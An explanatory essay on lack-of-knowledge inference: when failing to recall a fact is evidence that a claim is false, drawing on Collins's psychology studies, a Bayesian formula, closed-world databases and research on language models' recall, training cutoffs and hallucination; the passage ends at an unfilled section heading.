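# Reasoning from the absence of expected knowledge in language models

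## What it means to infer from missing knowledge

In a lack-of-knowledge inference, a person concludes that a claim is probably false because they don't know it to be true and would expect to if it were. People make such inferences constantly. The usual example comes from *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981), in which two cognitive scientists asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he hadn't. Asked how he knew, he laughed and said, "It's not something that one would forget." When pressed again, he added only that he didn't think he had ever seen Nixon in person, although he could remember seeing John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

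A man concluded that he had never shaken Nixon's hand because he couldn't remember doing so and thought he would remember shaking hands with a president. His conclusion depended mostly on that expectation. He had no memory of *not* shaking Nixon's hand, and people rarely store memories of that kind. Gentner and Collins contrast this with someone who can't recall meeting an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps. This is weak evidence that they never met, since such a meeting is easy to forget. An expert in foreign affairs, though, would expect to remember even a minor diplomat, so for the expert the same failure to recall is much stronger evidence.

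The judgment can also shift in the middle of an answer. *Fragments of a Theory of Human Plausible Reasoning* (Collins, 1978) describes a man who thought the Nile was longer than the Mekong because a book he had read as a schoolboy about the world's big rivers included the Nile and the Amazon but not the Mekong. He then added that the book might have given an American view, from a time when Americans paid the Mekong little attention. He had become less sure that he would have heard of the Mekong's length, though he had learned nothing new about the river.

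Researchers now ask whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can reason this way. Developers train these models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the models should retain at least a trace of many facts.

### Refutation and plain ignorance

A more direct way to reject a claim is refutation, in which a known fact rules the claim out. For example, the claim that Canada hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics is false because Barcelona hosted them. This reasoning doesn't depend on how much else one knows about Canada.

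When asked whether something is true, people seem to look first for a fact that contradicts it. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) asked whether Portuguese was the language of Mexico and were told that Spanish was. When people cannot find a contradiction, they sometimes infer from their lack of knowledge that the answer is no. Collins and colleagues built both strategies into SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography. To decide whether Guyana produced rubber, SCHOLAR used its entries for Peru and Colombia, which do produce it. It answered "no" more confidently the more prominent rubber was in those entries and the more information it had stored about Guyana's farm products.

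The two strategies overlap more than the Barcelona case suggests. One of the people questioned said that Philadelphia was not in New Jersey because it was in Pennsylvania. That reasoning works only if there is a single Philadelphia, and there is another in Mississippi. Having found one answer, people take it to be the only one, which Collins and colleagues call the uniqueness assumption. So a refutation can include a small inference from absence, such as "if there were a second Philadelphia nearby, I would have heard of it."

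A missing entry supports a negative conclusion when the record is complete, but not when it reflects plain ignorance. If a complete catalogue of a moon rock collection lists no basalt, then the collection has none. If a geography database happens to contain no American volcanoes, the sensible reply to a question about them is "I don't know". Most human knowledge is incomplete like the database, and people who forget this make mistakes. Asked where else in South America there was oil besides Venezuela, one respondent said "not particularly", apparently because he thought he would have known. Other South American countries were in fact making money from oil, though less than Venezuela.

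Some fact-checking systems deal with this danger by banning the inference. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that extracts a model's encyclopedic knowledge and checks it, uses a prompt that allows the verdict "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement contradicting the claim. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without that rule, a careless checker treats every omission as a falsehood and inflates the error count. The rule is good practice for a checker with limited evidence, but it is too strong as a general principle because it would also forbid the man's answer about Nixon. People store few negative facts (Collins and colleagues mention that Mexico has no king), so anyone who followed the rule everywhere would be unable to reject a large share of plainly false claims.

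### Three claims

Three invented claims illustrate the differences. Each example assumes that a search of memory finds nothing for or against the claim.

| Claim | Would a true claim have left a memory? | Response to a blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Canadian prime minister won an Olympic medal while in office. | Almost certainly | Denial |
| A deputy mayor of a small town once won a provincial medal. | Probably not | Abstention |
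| A prime minister won an Olympic medal last month, after the model's training data ended. | No | Abstention |

Denial means stating that a claim is false or that a thing does not exist, whereas abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge.

The prime-minister claim resembles the Nixon handshake. Biographies don't mention that their subjects never won an Olympic medal, so there is nothing to refute the claim with. One could go through the two dozen or so people who have held the office, but would again only fail to recall a medal for each. One denies the claim because one would expect newspapers, biographies and quiz books all to have carried such a story.

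The claim about the deputy mayor is like the undersecretary example. It may well be true of someone, but local papers might have reported the medal only once, and few other people would have written about it.

Fame makes no difference for the last-month claim. The event would be front-page news around the world, but a model whose training data ended before it happened would still contain no trace of it. The three cases differ in expected retrieval, the probability that a fact would be recalled if it were true. The higher that probability, the more a failure to recall the fact should lower one's belief in it.

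### How facts get into a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the network text and adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one). After enough text about France, the network continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The weights store this fact in the sense that they produce the right continuation, but the model has no explicit entry listing Paris as the capital of France.

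*The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that research has linked factual associations largely to a model's MLP layers. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed individual facts through the training of an open model and tested each in several formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one shared record, a fact that the model could produce in one format should also have appeared in any other format it could already handle, but in 48% of the cases they could test, it had not. They also found small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In a typical result, on countries' official languages, disabling such a set cut accuracy on its target by 29 to 89%, but by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

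Gaps in a language model's knowledge are hard to spot. A database can show a missing fact as an empty field, but a language model has no fields. It computes a probability for every possible next word whatever the question, so it always produces some output, even when it lacks the relevant fact.

How well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the training text repeats it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added invented facts to the training text and tracked how well the model learned them. Each encounter strengthened a fact slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on Wikipedia and counted how often the two names in each fact appeared in the same sentence. The models picked the right answer from a list 26 to 33% of the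 time for facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79 to 89% of the time for the more frequent facts.

This unevenness is useful for the lack-of-knowledge inference. Models absorb prominent facts much more reliably than obscure ones, so a gap in a model's knowledge about a prime minister is more informative than a gap about a deputy mayor. If models absorbed facts at random, both gaps would be equally informative.

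A model's failure to recall something is weaker evidence than one might hope, because a model may contain a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it in the original article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when asked directly, and 11 to 12% even when they could write out some reasoning first. These figures probably overstate how often a model would fail on an ordinary question, because recall required success on four differently worded questions, two of which ran from the answer back to the subject. Of the facts it had encoded, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 85% of those from the most-visited pages and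 63% of those from the least-visited. When a model fails to recall an obscure fact, it may therefore have encoded the fact but been unable to retrieve it from the question asked.

### Base models, chat models and the training cutoff

Training on raw text, or pretraining, yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if completing an exam paper. In post-training, developers use example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to turn it into a chat model, which responds as an assistant. Pretraining supplies most of the facts, but whether the chat model responds with "that never happened", "I don't know" or an invented answer depends a good deal on post-training.

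A model's training cutoff is the date after which events are absent from its training data. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September 2026. Even a new model is therefore months out of date when it is released, and the gap grows for as long as people use it.

To handle the last-month claim, a model needs some idea of where its own data ends. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested for this using verb tense. They gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2030 there" and noted the year at which the most likely verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across 13 base models, the switch came within about ten months of the true cutoff on average. Direct questions produced less accurate answers. Base versions of the open model OLMo 2,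 whose data runs to 2023, gave widely varying years that averaged between 2011 and 2016. They consistently answered 2023 only after the first stage of post-training.

Chat models are often wrong about their own cutoffs. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events to find the point at which accuracy dropped. xAI's Grok-4 answered well up to late 2024 but gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its accuracy dropped. Some models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy declined in early 2023 and collapsed at the end of 2024. A model can also be wrong when it reports knowing nothing about a period. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied any knowledge of events from November 2023 onward. When a prompt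 suggested that its cutoff fell in that month, it gave details of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November.

### Hallucination, abstention and how researchers measure them

When a model lacks a fact and answers anyway, the result is often a hallucination, a fluent answer with no basis in fact or in what the model has learned. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

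Their explanation is partly statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them, and a single mention is rarely enough. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they predict that a base model will hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday facts. The rest of their explanation concerns incentives. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. Developers who tune their models to such tests therefore reward guessing.

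Some tests now count abstentions separately. Anthropic (2026) reports asking its Claude models questions on 41 subjects without internet access and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got more right than its predecessor but also slightly more wrong, and a plain accuracy score would not show the increase in wrong answers. These three marks are still too few for testing the lack-of-knowledge inference, because a test must also distinguish "I don't know whether a prime minister won a medal" from "no prime minister did".

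Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from them, such as whether the name in a question belongs to a real person. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that activations carry signals about whether an answer will be accurate. The common score for such a signal is AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect separation. In this example, it is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen invented one. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

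### Two questions about the gap

A language model's ability to make this inference depends on whether it can detect a gap in its knowledge and determine what the gap means. Here, "detect" means only that the model's activations or output differ between facts it can retrieve and facts it cannot, which does not imply awareness.

The three claims separate these abilities. A model that makes up a sport and a year for the prime minister's medal has not responded to the gap in its knowledge at all. A model that replies "I have no information about that" to all three claims gets two of them right without considering how strongly the gap counts against each claim. A model that denies all three hasn't considered this either. Denying the prime-minister claim while abstaining on the deputy-mayor claim would be evidence that a model had made that judgment.

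Even that pattern has another possible explanation. Heads of government rarely win Olympic medals, so a model might reject the prime-minister claim merely because it sounds absurd. The last-month claim helps test this because it sounds just as absurd, but the model's lack of knowledge about it is not evidence that it is false. A model that reasons from its own missing knowledge should treat the two claims differently. It may call last month's medal surprising, but it should not say that it would have heard about it.

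## When missing knowledge counts against a claim

A model's failure to recall the medal is strong evidence against the claim if the supposed recipient is the prime minister, but weak evidence if it is the deputy mayor. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference is.

### The formula

Besides expected retrieval, h, the calculation needs a prior, p, and a false-retrieval rate, f. The prior is the probability one gave the claim before searching memory for it, and f is the chance of seeming to find a record of the claim when it is false. For example, someone might "remember" the prime minister's medal because another politician once won one.

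A search can come up blank because the claim is true and memory missed it, which has probability p(1 − h). It can also come up blank because the claim is false and no spurious memory turned up, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that the claim is true, given a blank, is the share of all blanks that come from true claims:

P(true | no record) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

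Suppose that p is 0.2 and f is 0 for all three medal claims, so that only h differs. For the prime minister, let h be 0.95, and imagine a thousand such claims. Of the 200 that are true, the model recalls 190 and fails to recall ten. It recalls none of the 800 false ones. Ten of the 810 claims it doesn't recall are therefore true, or about 1.2%. For the deputy mayor, let h be 0.1. The model now fails to recall 180 of the 200 true claims, so a failure to recall lowers the probability only from 20% to 18.4%. For the medal won last month, after the training data ended, h is 0 and the probability stays at 20%.

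The equal priors are only for illustration. A realistic prior for a prime minister winning an Olympic medal in office might be one in ten thousand. With that prior, one should also disbelieve the last-month claim, but only because of the prior.

The formula is easier to use with odds. A blank multiplies the odds that a claim is true by (1 − h)/(1 − f), so it counts against the claim whenever h is larger than f. In the prime minister's case, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 80.

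This result contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it when UN inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, showed that the saying is false under modest assumptions. If we aren't already certain of a claim, and the evidence we look for is more likely to turn up when the claim is true than when it is false, then failing to find it lowers the claim's probability, though perhaps only slightly.

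Stephens adds that one must have looked. A person who never looks at the snow outside a cabin will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear has visited. Background knowledge matters too. If a friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is no evidence that the bears stayed away.

### When memory supplies a false record

If f is 0, every apparent record is genuine, so finding one proves the claim true. Now let f be 0.3, so that the reasoner seems to recall three in ten false claims. By the same reasoning as before, a claim with an apparent record is true with probability ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

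| Claim | h | Blank, f = 0 | Blank, f = 0.3 | Apparent record, f = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime minister's medal | 0.95 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 44% |
| Deputy mayor's medal | 0.1 | 18.4% | 24.3% | 7.7% |
| Last month's medal | 0 | 20% | 26.3% | 0% |

Recalling nothing about the prime minister is still strong evidence against the claim, but seeming to remember the medal is now much weaker evidence that the claim is true. Of a thousand such claims, 190 true ones and 240 false ones now seem familiar, so a claim that seems familiar is more likely false than true.

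In the deputy mayor's row, seeming to remember the medal makes it *less* likely that anyone won it, because f is larger than h. This reasoner produces false memories of such things more often than true ones. In the last row, the training data could not contain the event, so any apparent record of it must be spurious.

False records also come from external sources. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, mention that *Der Spiegel* published an obituary of the elder George Bush online on 30 December 2012, almost six years before he died.

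### From a probability to an answer

Whether a probability of 1.2% justifies answering "no" rather than "I don't know" depends on the penalties for abstaining and for being wrong. Suppose abstaining loses 1 point, because it leaves the questioner without an answer, and a wrong answer in either direction loses 10. Denying a claim that has probability q of being true then loses 10q points on average. Denying is better than abstaining when q is below 10%, and affirming is better than abstaining when q is above 90%.

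With these losses, the best responses are the ones that seemed right for the three claims. Denying the prime minister's medal has an expected loss of about 0.12, far less than abstaining. The expected loss is 1.84 for denying the deputy mayor's medal and 2 for denying last month's, so abstaining is better in both cases. False familiarity can also make abstaining better than answering. A reasoner who recalls the prime minister's medal should affirm the claim if f is 0, but abstain if f is 44%.

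The responses change if the penalties for wrong answers and for abstaining change, even if the evidence stays the same. A pharmacist might be unable to recall any dangerous interaction between two drugs, with a 95% chance of recalling one if it existed. If a wrong "no" is a thousand times worse than having to look it up, the remaining 1.2% risk is far too high to answer from memory. At the other extreme are the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, on which abstaining never improves the score. With a prior of 0.2, a model would maximise its score on such a test by denying all three medal claims, including the one about which it could have no evidence.

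### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks traditionally list this reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance, an idea that goes back to John Locke. The stock example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Ignorance* cites Senator Joe McCarthy, who presented a supposed Communist in the State Department while admitting he had little information beyond a statement that there was "nothing in the files to disprove his Communist connections."

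Yet people often rely on arguments of the same form, and many of them are good. In *Arguments from Ignorance*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1995) argues at length that the pattern is reasonable in some situations and fallacious in others. As Stephens reconstructs Walton's analysis, the good cases have a valid form: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it; I have none; therefore it is false. The argument then depends on whether the "if" sentence is true. For McCarthy's argument, that sentence would be "if this man had no Communist connections, the files would contain proof of that", which is absurd because personnel files rarely contain such proof.

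Walton's version treats the "if" sentence as either true or false, but most real cases fall in between. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn replaced it with a probability. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), they concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir extended the analysis in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005) and found that people's ratings of such arguments broadly fit it. Their usual example is a drug trial. "No toxic effects appeared, so the drug isn't toxic" is a good argument if the trial would have revealed toxicity and a poor one otherwise. In medical testing terms, h is the test's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate.

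The ghost argument moves from a missing *disproof* to a positive conclusion, and that move can be reasonable. Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with a staff picnic. The organiser, asked whether Smith is coming, replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has answered the invitation yet, Smith's silence is no evidence that he is coming. If everybody has answered, he is coming. Between these extremes, the formula gives intermediate answers. Suppose Smith was equally likely to come or not, and 90% of the staff have replied, regardless of whether they plan to come. The chance that he isn't coming is then 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%. The ghost argument has the same structure, but it is weak because nobody has a test that could detect ghosts and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

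One could also object that the person arguing for ghosts has illegitimately shifted the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the argument as bad. If missing evidence can sometimes be a good reason to believe something, we still have to explain why it isn't one here.

*There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* raises a different objection. Its abstract claims, in general terms, that some good arguments from ignorance do not depend on what one would know. Criminal trials are a plausible example, since a court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove guilt, even though a careful criminal might have left no evidence. But an acquittal is a decision about what to do. Most legal systems treat convicting an innocent person as much worse than freeing a guilty one, which explains the acquittal well enough. The court can acquit without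 believing that the defendant is innocent, so the example does not refute the formula as an account of belief.

### Databases and older brothers

Computer scientists met the same problem when they built programs that answer questions from stored facts. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that it doesn't. Reiter named this the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that can't be proved from the database as false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the answer unknown.

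Reiter argues for the closed world partly because it reduces the number of facts a database must store. He gives a table of four teachers and three students with four entries for who teaches whom. If asked who does *not* teach student B, a program using ordinary logic can't name anyone, because the table contains no negative facts. One could add the eight missing negatives by hand, but in a real database they would vastly outnumber the positive entries. Under the closed world, the database stores only the positive facts, and the program treats each missing entry as a "no".

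That works only if the database leaves nothing out, and Reiter says the method "presumes total knowledge about the domain". In the formula, this means setting h to 1, which makes the probability after a blank zero whatever the prior was. An airline can guarantee such completeness for its own flights, but nobody can guarantee it for a language model's training data or for most lists that a user might paste into a prompt.

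The assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a database records only that a flight leaves from gate 4 or gate 5. Neither gate can be proved from this record, so the assumption implies that the flight leaves from neither, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that this never happens in a consistent database whose facts and rules contain no such "either-or" conclusions. A reasoner who uses probabilities avoids the problem by giving each gate a 50% chance.

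Robert Moore, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, studied what a reasoner believes about its own knowledge rather than what a database contains. In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Moore (1985) asks why he believes that he has no older brother. He believes it because he thinks he would know if he had one, not because his parents told him or because he worked it out from clues. He calls this autoepistemic reasoning, meaning reasoning about one's own knowledge.

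Moore contrasts this reasoning with default reasoning, which relies on what is typical. Someone who believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons might guess that a particular graduate is one. If the guess is wrong, the belief about most graduates can still be true. But if Moore discovered that he had an older brother, he would have to give up both his conclusion that he had none and his premise that he would have known about one.

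Moore's logic, like Reiter's database, sets h to 1. This is slightly too high, because Moore could have an older brother whom his parents gave up for adoption before he was born. If h is 0.99 and the prior probability of a brother is 0.2, the probability that he has a brother when he recalls none is about 0.25%. That is low enough for most purposes, and later evidence could still raise it.

### What makes h high or low

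For most facts, h depends on other people. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examined this dependence in works including *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). He calls a belief coverage-based if a person holds it because their sources have not reported otherwise. Most people believe the Eiffel Tower is standing today partly because they have not heard that it collapsed.

Pedersen and Kallestrup list five conditions that Goldberg places on such beliefs. A source must exist, it must cover the subject reliably, enough time must have passed for news to get out, and the person must be someone a report would have reached. The person must also have heard nothing. The value of h is roughly the product of the probabilities of the other four conditions. If each holds with probability 0.9, given the ones before it, h is only 0.66. After a blank, a claim with a prior of 0.2 then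 has a probability of about 8%, compared with 1.2% when h was 0.95.

The chain for a language model is similar. Somebody must have written about the event, the text must have entered the training data, training must have encoded the fact in the weights, and the question must prompt the model to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes fail at the last step and don't recall facts they have encoded.

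People can't usually estimate each link, so they need simpler cues. Collins illustrates several with the question of whether Henry Kissinger was six feet six inches tall. Someone who has never heard that he was can infer that he wasn't, because Kissinger was so famous that they would expect to know. The same inference about Senator John Stennis would be weaker. The inference about Kissinger is stronger if the person knows a lot about his appearance, or knows that other politicians are unusually tall. It would be stronger still if the question were whether he was missing a leg, because people would mention that more often than his height.

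Rarity affects both the prior and h. Kissinger is less likely to have been seven feet two than six feet six, which lowers the prior, and people would be more likely to remark on the greater height, which raises h.

### When the estimate of h is wrong

The formula needs a value for h, which the reasoner has to estimate, and a bad estimate does the most damage when it is too high. If someone puts h at 0.95 when it is really 0.3, they will give a claim with a prior of 0.2 a 1.2% chance of being true after a blank, when the correct figure is about 15%. With the penalties used earlier, they will deny a claim on which they should have abstained. Overestimating h matters much less if they expected to know little. Putting h at 0.2 when it is really 0.1 lowers the result only from 18.4% to 16.7%.

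Goldberg describes a mistake of this sort in the Illinois Times. He told a friend that extreme poverty around the world had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard, but the fall had received relatively little coverage. Someone who follows the news closely knows a lot about world affairs, which gives them plenty of Collins's cues for a high h, but that knowledge comes from the same sources that left the fact out.

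Local news shows how hard such errors are to notice. Goldberg points out that many people still assume a level of local coverage that ended when so many outlets closed. When a newspaper stops reporting on the local prison, its readers hear of fewer problems there, just as they would if the prison had improved. They can't tell from the lack of reports which has happened, so h can fall a long way without their estimate of it changing.

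The inference also tends to end the conversation that might correct it. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's coverage as a special case of Walton's account of how arguments close, with very little exchange between the two sides. Goldberg's friend was talking to someone who knew about the fall in poverty, but disbelieved him because he hadn't heard about it himself.

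A partial remedy is to admit uncertainty about h. Suppose a reasoner is 80% sure that they know a subject well, where h is 0.95, and thinks there is a 20% chance that they hardly know it, where h is 0.1. If how well they know the subject doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, the formula needs only the average h, which is 0.78. Drawing a blank then leaves the claim's probability at about 5%, four times the figure for someone who assumed they knew the subject well, and that difference would matter a great deal in the pharmacist's case.

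This helps only if the reasoner suspects that their knowledge is thin, as the man who doubted his schoolbook's coverage of the Mekong did. A better check is to count how many facts on a list about the subject the reasoner knows. The list has to come from someone else, because a reasoner who writes it from memory will know every item on it.

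## How people judge what they know and reject what they cannot recall

People usually can't test their knowledge before they answer a question, so they rely on a feeling about whether they know the answer. Psychologists have measured that feeling since the 1960s. To make a lack-of-knowledge inference, a person must judge whether a fact is missing from memory or only slow to come to mind, and whether it should have been there. Psychologists have mostly studied these two judgments in separate experiments.

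### The feeling of knowing

A feeling of knowing is a judgment about whether one knows an answer, made before or without recalling it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the procedure that most later studies have used. Participants tried to recall the answer to a question. If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then took a multiple-choice test. In Hart's two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, these judgments predicted fairly accurately whether people would recognise the answer.

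Nelson and colleagues found that the feeling of knowing also predicts how well people relearn an answer they have forgotten, and that people with a stronger feeling search longer before giving up. The link with search time held only when people gave no answer, and it disappeared or reversed when they had guessed wrongly.

The feeling of knowing differs from expected retrieval, or h. Someone with a strong feeling of knowing thinks the answer is in memory. Someone who puts h high thinks the fact *would* be in memory if the claim were true, and may be quite sure that it isn't there. The man who denied shaking Nixon's hand put h high without having a feeling of knowing. He believed he would remember the handshake if it had happened, and he felt that there was no memory of it to find.

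### Where the feeling comes from

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory even when they can't retrieve it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, where one can look for a file's name without opening the file. With such a directory, people would be very good at the first step of the inference, because if a name weren't listed, the fact wouldn't be in memory.

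Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, rejects the directory explanation and argues that the usual procedure makes other explanations hard to test. Suppose an experimenter asks for the tiny principality between France and Spain, and one person answers "Andorra" and another "Liechtenstein". The experimenter will typically move on after "Andorra" but ask the second person to judge their feeling of knowing. Neither person can tell who is right, but the second can take the follow-up question as a hint that "Liechtenstein" was wrong.

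A second explanation is that the feeling of knowing comes from the question, not from the stored answer. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, participants had to say quickly whether they could recall the answer or would have to work it out. They felt they knew an answer more often when they did know it, which is consistent with detecting stored answers, but they also felt this about new problems made from numbers they had often seen. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) explain in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* that practice on 25 + 39 made people more likely to think they knew 25 + 46 or 25 × 39.

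Schunn and colleagues (1997) argue that people use this rapid feeling to decide whether to retrieve an answer or compute it. In their experiments, the feeling grew with exposure to a problem even when people had too little time to find the answer. Similarly, showing people words from a general knowledge question in advance makes them more confident that they know the answer, but no more likely to recall or recognise it. Showing them the answer in advance generally doesn't strengthen the feeling. This is hard to reconcile with Hart's account, because a monitor that detects stored answers should respond when people have just seen the answer.

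Koriat's explanation is that people try to retrieve the answer and notice how much comes to mind. In one of his experiments, participants studied strings of letters, recalled as many letters as they could, and then judged whether they would recognise the whole string. Their confidence rose with the number of letters they produced, correct or not, and with how quickly the letters came.

This method usually works because most of what comes to mind is right. In one experiment, the correlation between the feeling of knowing and later recognition was 0.55, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of letters each person recalled predicted recognition just as well, at 0.58. But on questions that bring mostly wrong information to mind, people feel surest about the answers they are least likely to recognise.

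Koriat and Levy-Sadot combined the last two explanations. They proposed that a familiar question prompts people to search memory, and what they find can further strengthen their feeling of knowing the answer. An unfamiliar question prompts little searching, so how much they could have found has little effect on the feeling.

They got the idea from questions such as which US state Yale University is in. None of the Israelis who tried this question answered correctly, and 42% gave a wrong answer, naming at least nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% of them recognised it. Another group, asked the same question about the College of William and Mary, gave no answers and felt, correctly, that they didn't know. Both questions have the same fifty possible answers, but only Yale was familiar enough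 to make people consider some of them.

To test the account, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote 18 sets of four questions. One set asked who composed and who choreographed the ballets *Swan Lake* and *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name more composers than choreographers, and *Swan Lake* is the more familiar ballet. Forty students tried to answer and then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. Their estimates averaged 49% when the question named something familiar and 33% when it did not. Estimates were also higher when the answer belonged to a category with many members they could name (45% against 38%), although having more candidates should, if anything, make the right answer harder to pick. This difference appeared mainly when the question named something familiar.

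The result for familiarity is the more convincing of the two. A separate group of students correctly answered about 8% of the familiar questions and 7% of the unfamiliar ones, so a large difference in confidence came with almost no difference in knowledge. But the same group correctly answered 11% of the questions with many candidates and only 4% of those with few, so some of the extra confidence on questions with many candidates may have been justified. In a further experiment, the combined pattern appeared again when participants delayed their judgments but not when they judged immediately, as one would expect if familiarity acts first.

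If this account is right, a weak feeling of knowing cannot explain why the man answered "no" about Nixon. The name is very familiar and brings a great deal to mind, and both should strengthen the feeling.

### Fast and slow "don't know" answers

People asked for the phone number of Woody Allen's parents can reply "I have no idea" without bothering to search their memory (Koriat, 1995). Other "don't know" answers take longer. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) proposed that if a first search of memory finds nothing relevant, people stop and answer quickly. If it finds something relevant, they check whether it settles the question and answer "don't know" only after deciding that it doesn't.

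Familiarity can therefore slow people down even when it adds no knowledge. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite evidence that when experimenters made unanswerable questions more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know the answer.

Klin, Guzmán and Levine (1997), in *Knowing That You Don't Know*, extended this work to stories. Their participants were sometimes quicker to say "don't know" when a story had not mentioned something than when it had stated that the thing was unknown, even though that statement supplies the correct response. The statement can slow readers because it is a relevant memory that they have to find and examine, and they have no such memory when the story didn't mention the matter.

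Giving up early on some of the hardest questions in a series leaves people more time for the rest. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, notes that people spend the most time on these questions, where they are least likely to succeed.

But a short search provides weaker evidence of absence. A handshake with a president would probably come to mind at once, so even a brief search supports a denial. A meeting with an undersecretary might come to mind only after a minute spent thinking about old jobs and receptions, so someone who gives up after two seconds has learned very little about whether it happened. In the formula, h is the chance of finding the fact with the search one actually made.

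A quick "don't know" also differs from a quick "no". People who can't recall the phone number of Woody Allen's parents assume that it exists and don't expect to know it. They don't conclude that the parents had no telephone. Reaction times show how people notice that they have no relevant information, but not how they decide whether to answer "no" or "don't know" as a result.

### Collins's theory of plausible reasoning

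Collins based his theory on about 60 answers that four people gave to everyday questions, such as whether black princess phones exist and when they first drank beer. For each answer, he worked out which inferences the person seemed to be making and what made them more or less certain. Some were what he calls meta-inferences, which draw on people's beliefs about their own knowledge, and the most common of these was the lack-of-knowledge inference.

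Collins lists seven conditions that make the inference more certain, and the question about Kissinger's height illustrates most of them. Four of the seven concern how much the reasoner knows about related matters.

People rarely rely on this inference alone. In one tutoring session, a student suggested that farmers grew coffee in the Llanos, a savanna in Venezuela and Colombia. The tutor at first leaned towards "no" because he had no memory of coffee there and thought the rainfall was too unreliable. Then he remembered that a coffee region in Brazil seemed to extend into a savanna, and he ended with "I don't know". He still remembered nothing about coffee in the Llanos, but he now had a reason to think it was possible.

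One weakness of the method is that Collins had to infer people's reasoning from what they said. One person, asked whether a goose can quack, said no and explained that its vocal cords were different from a duck's. Collins thinks the person may also have reasoned that anyone who knows that geese honk would know if they quacked. He marks this step only as "possible" because the person could have given much the same answer without it.

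### Rating what other people have forgotten

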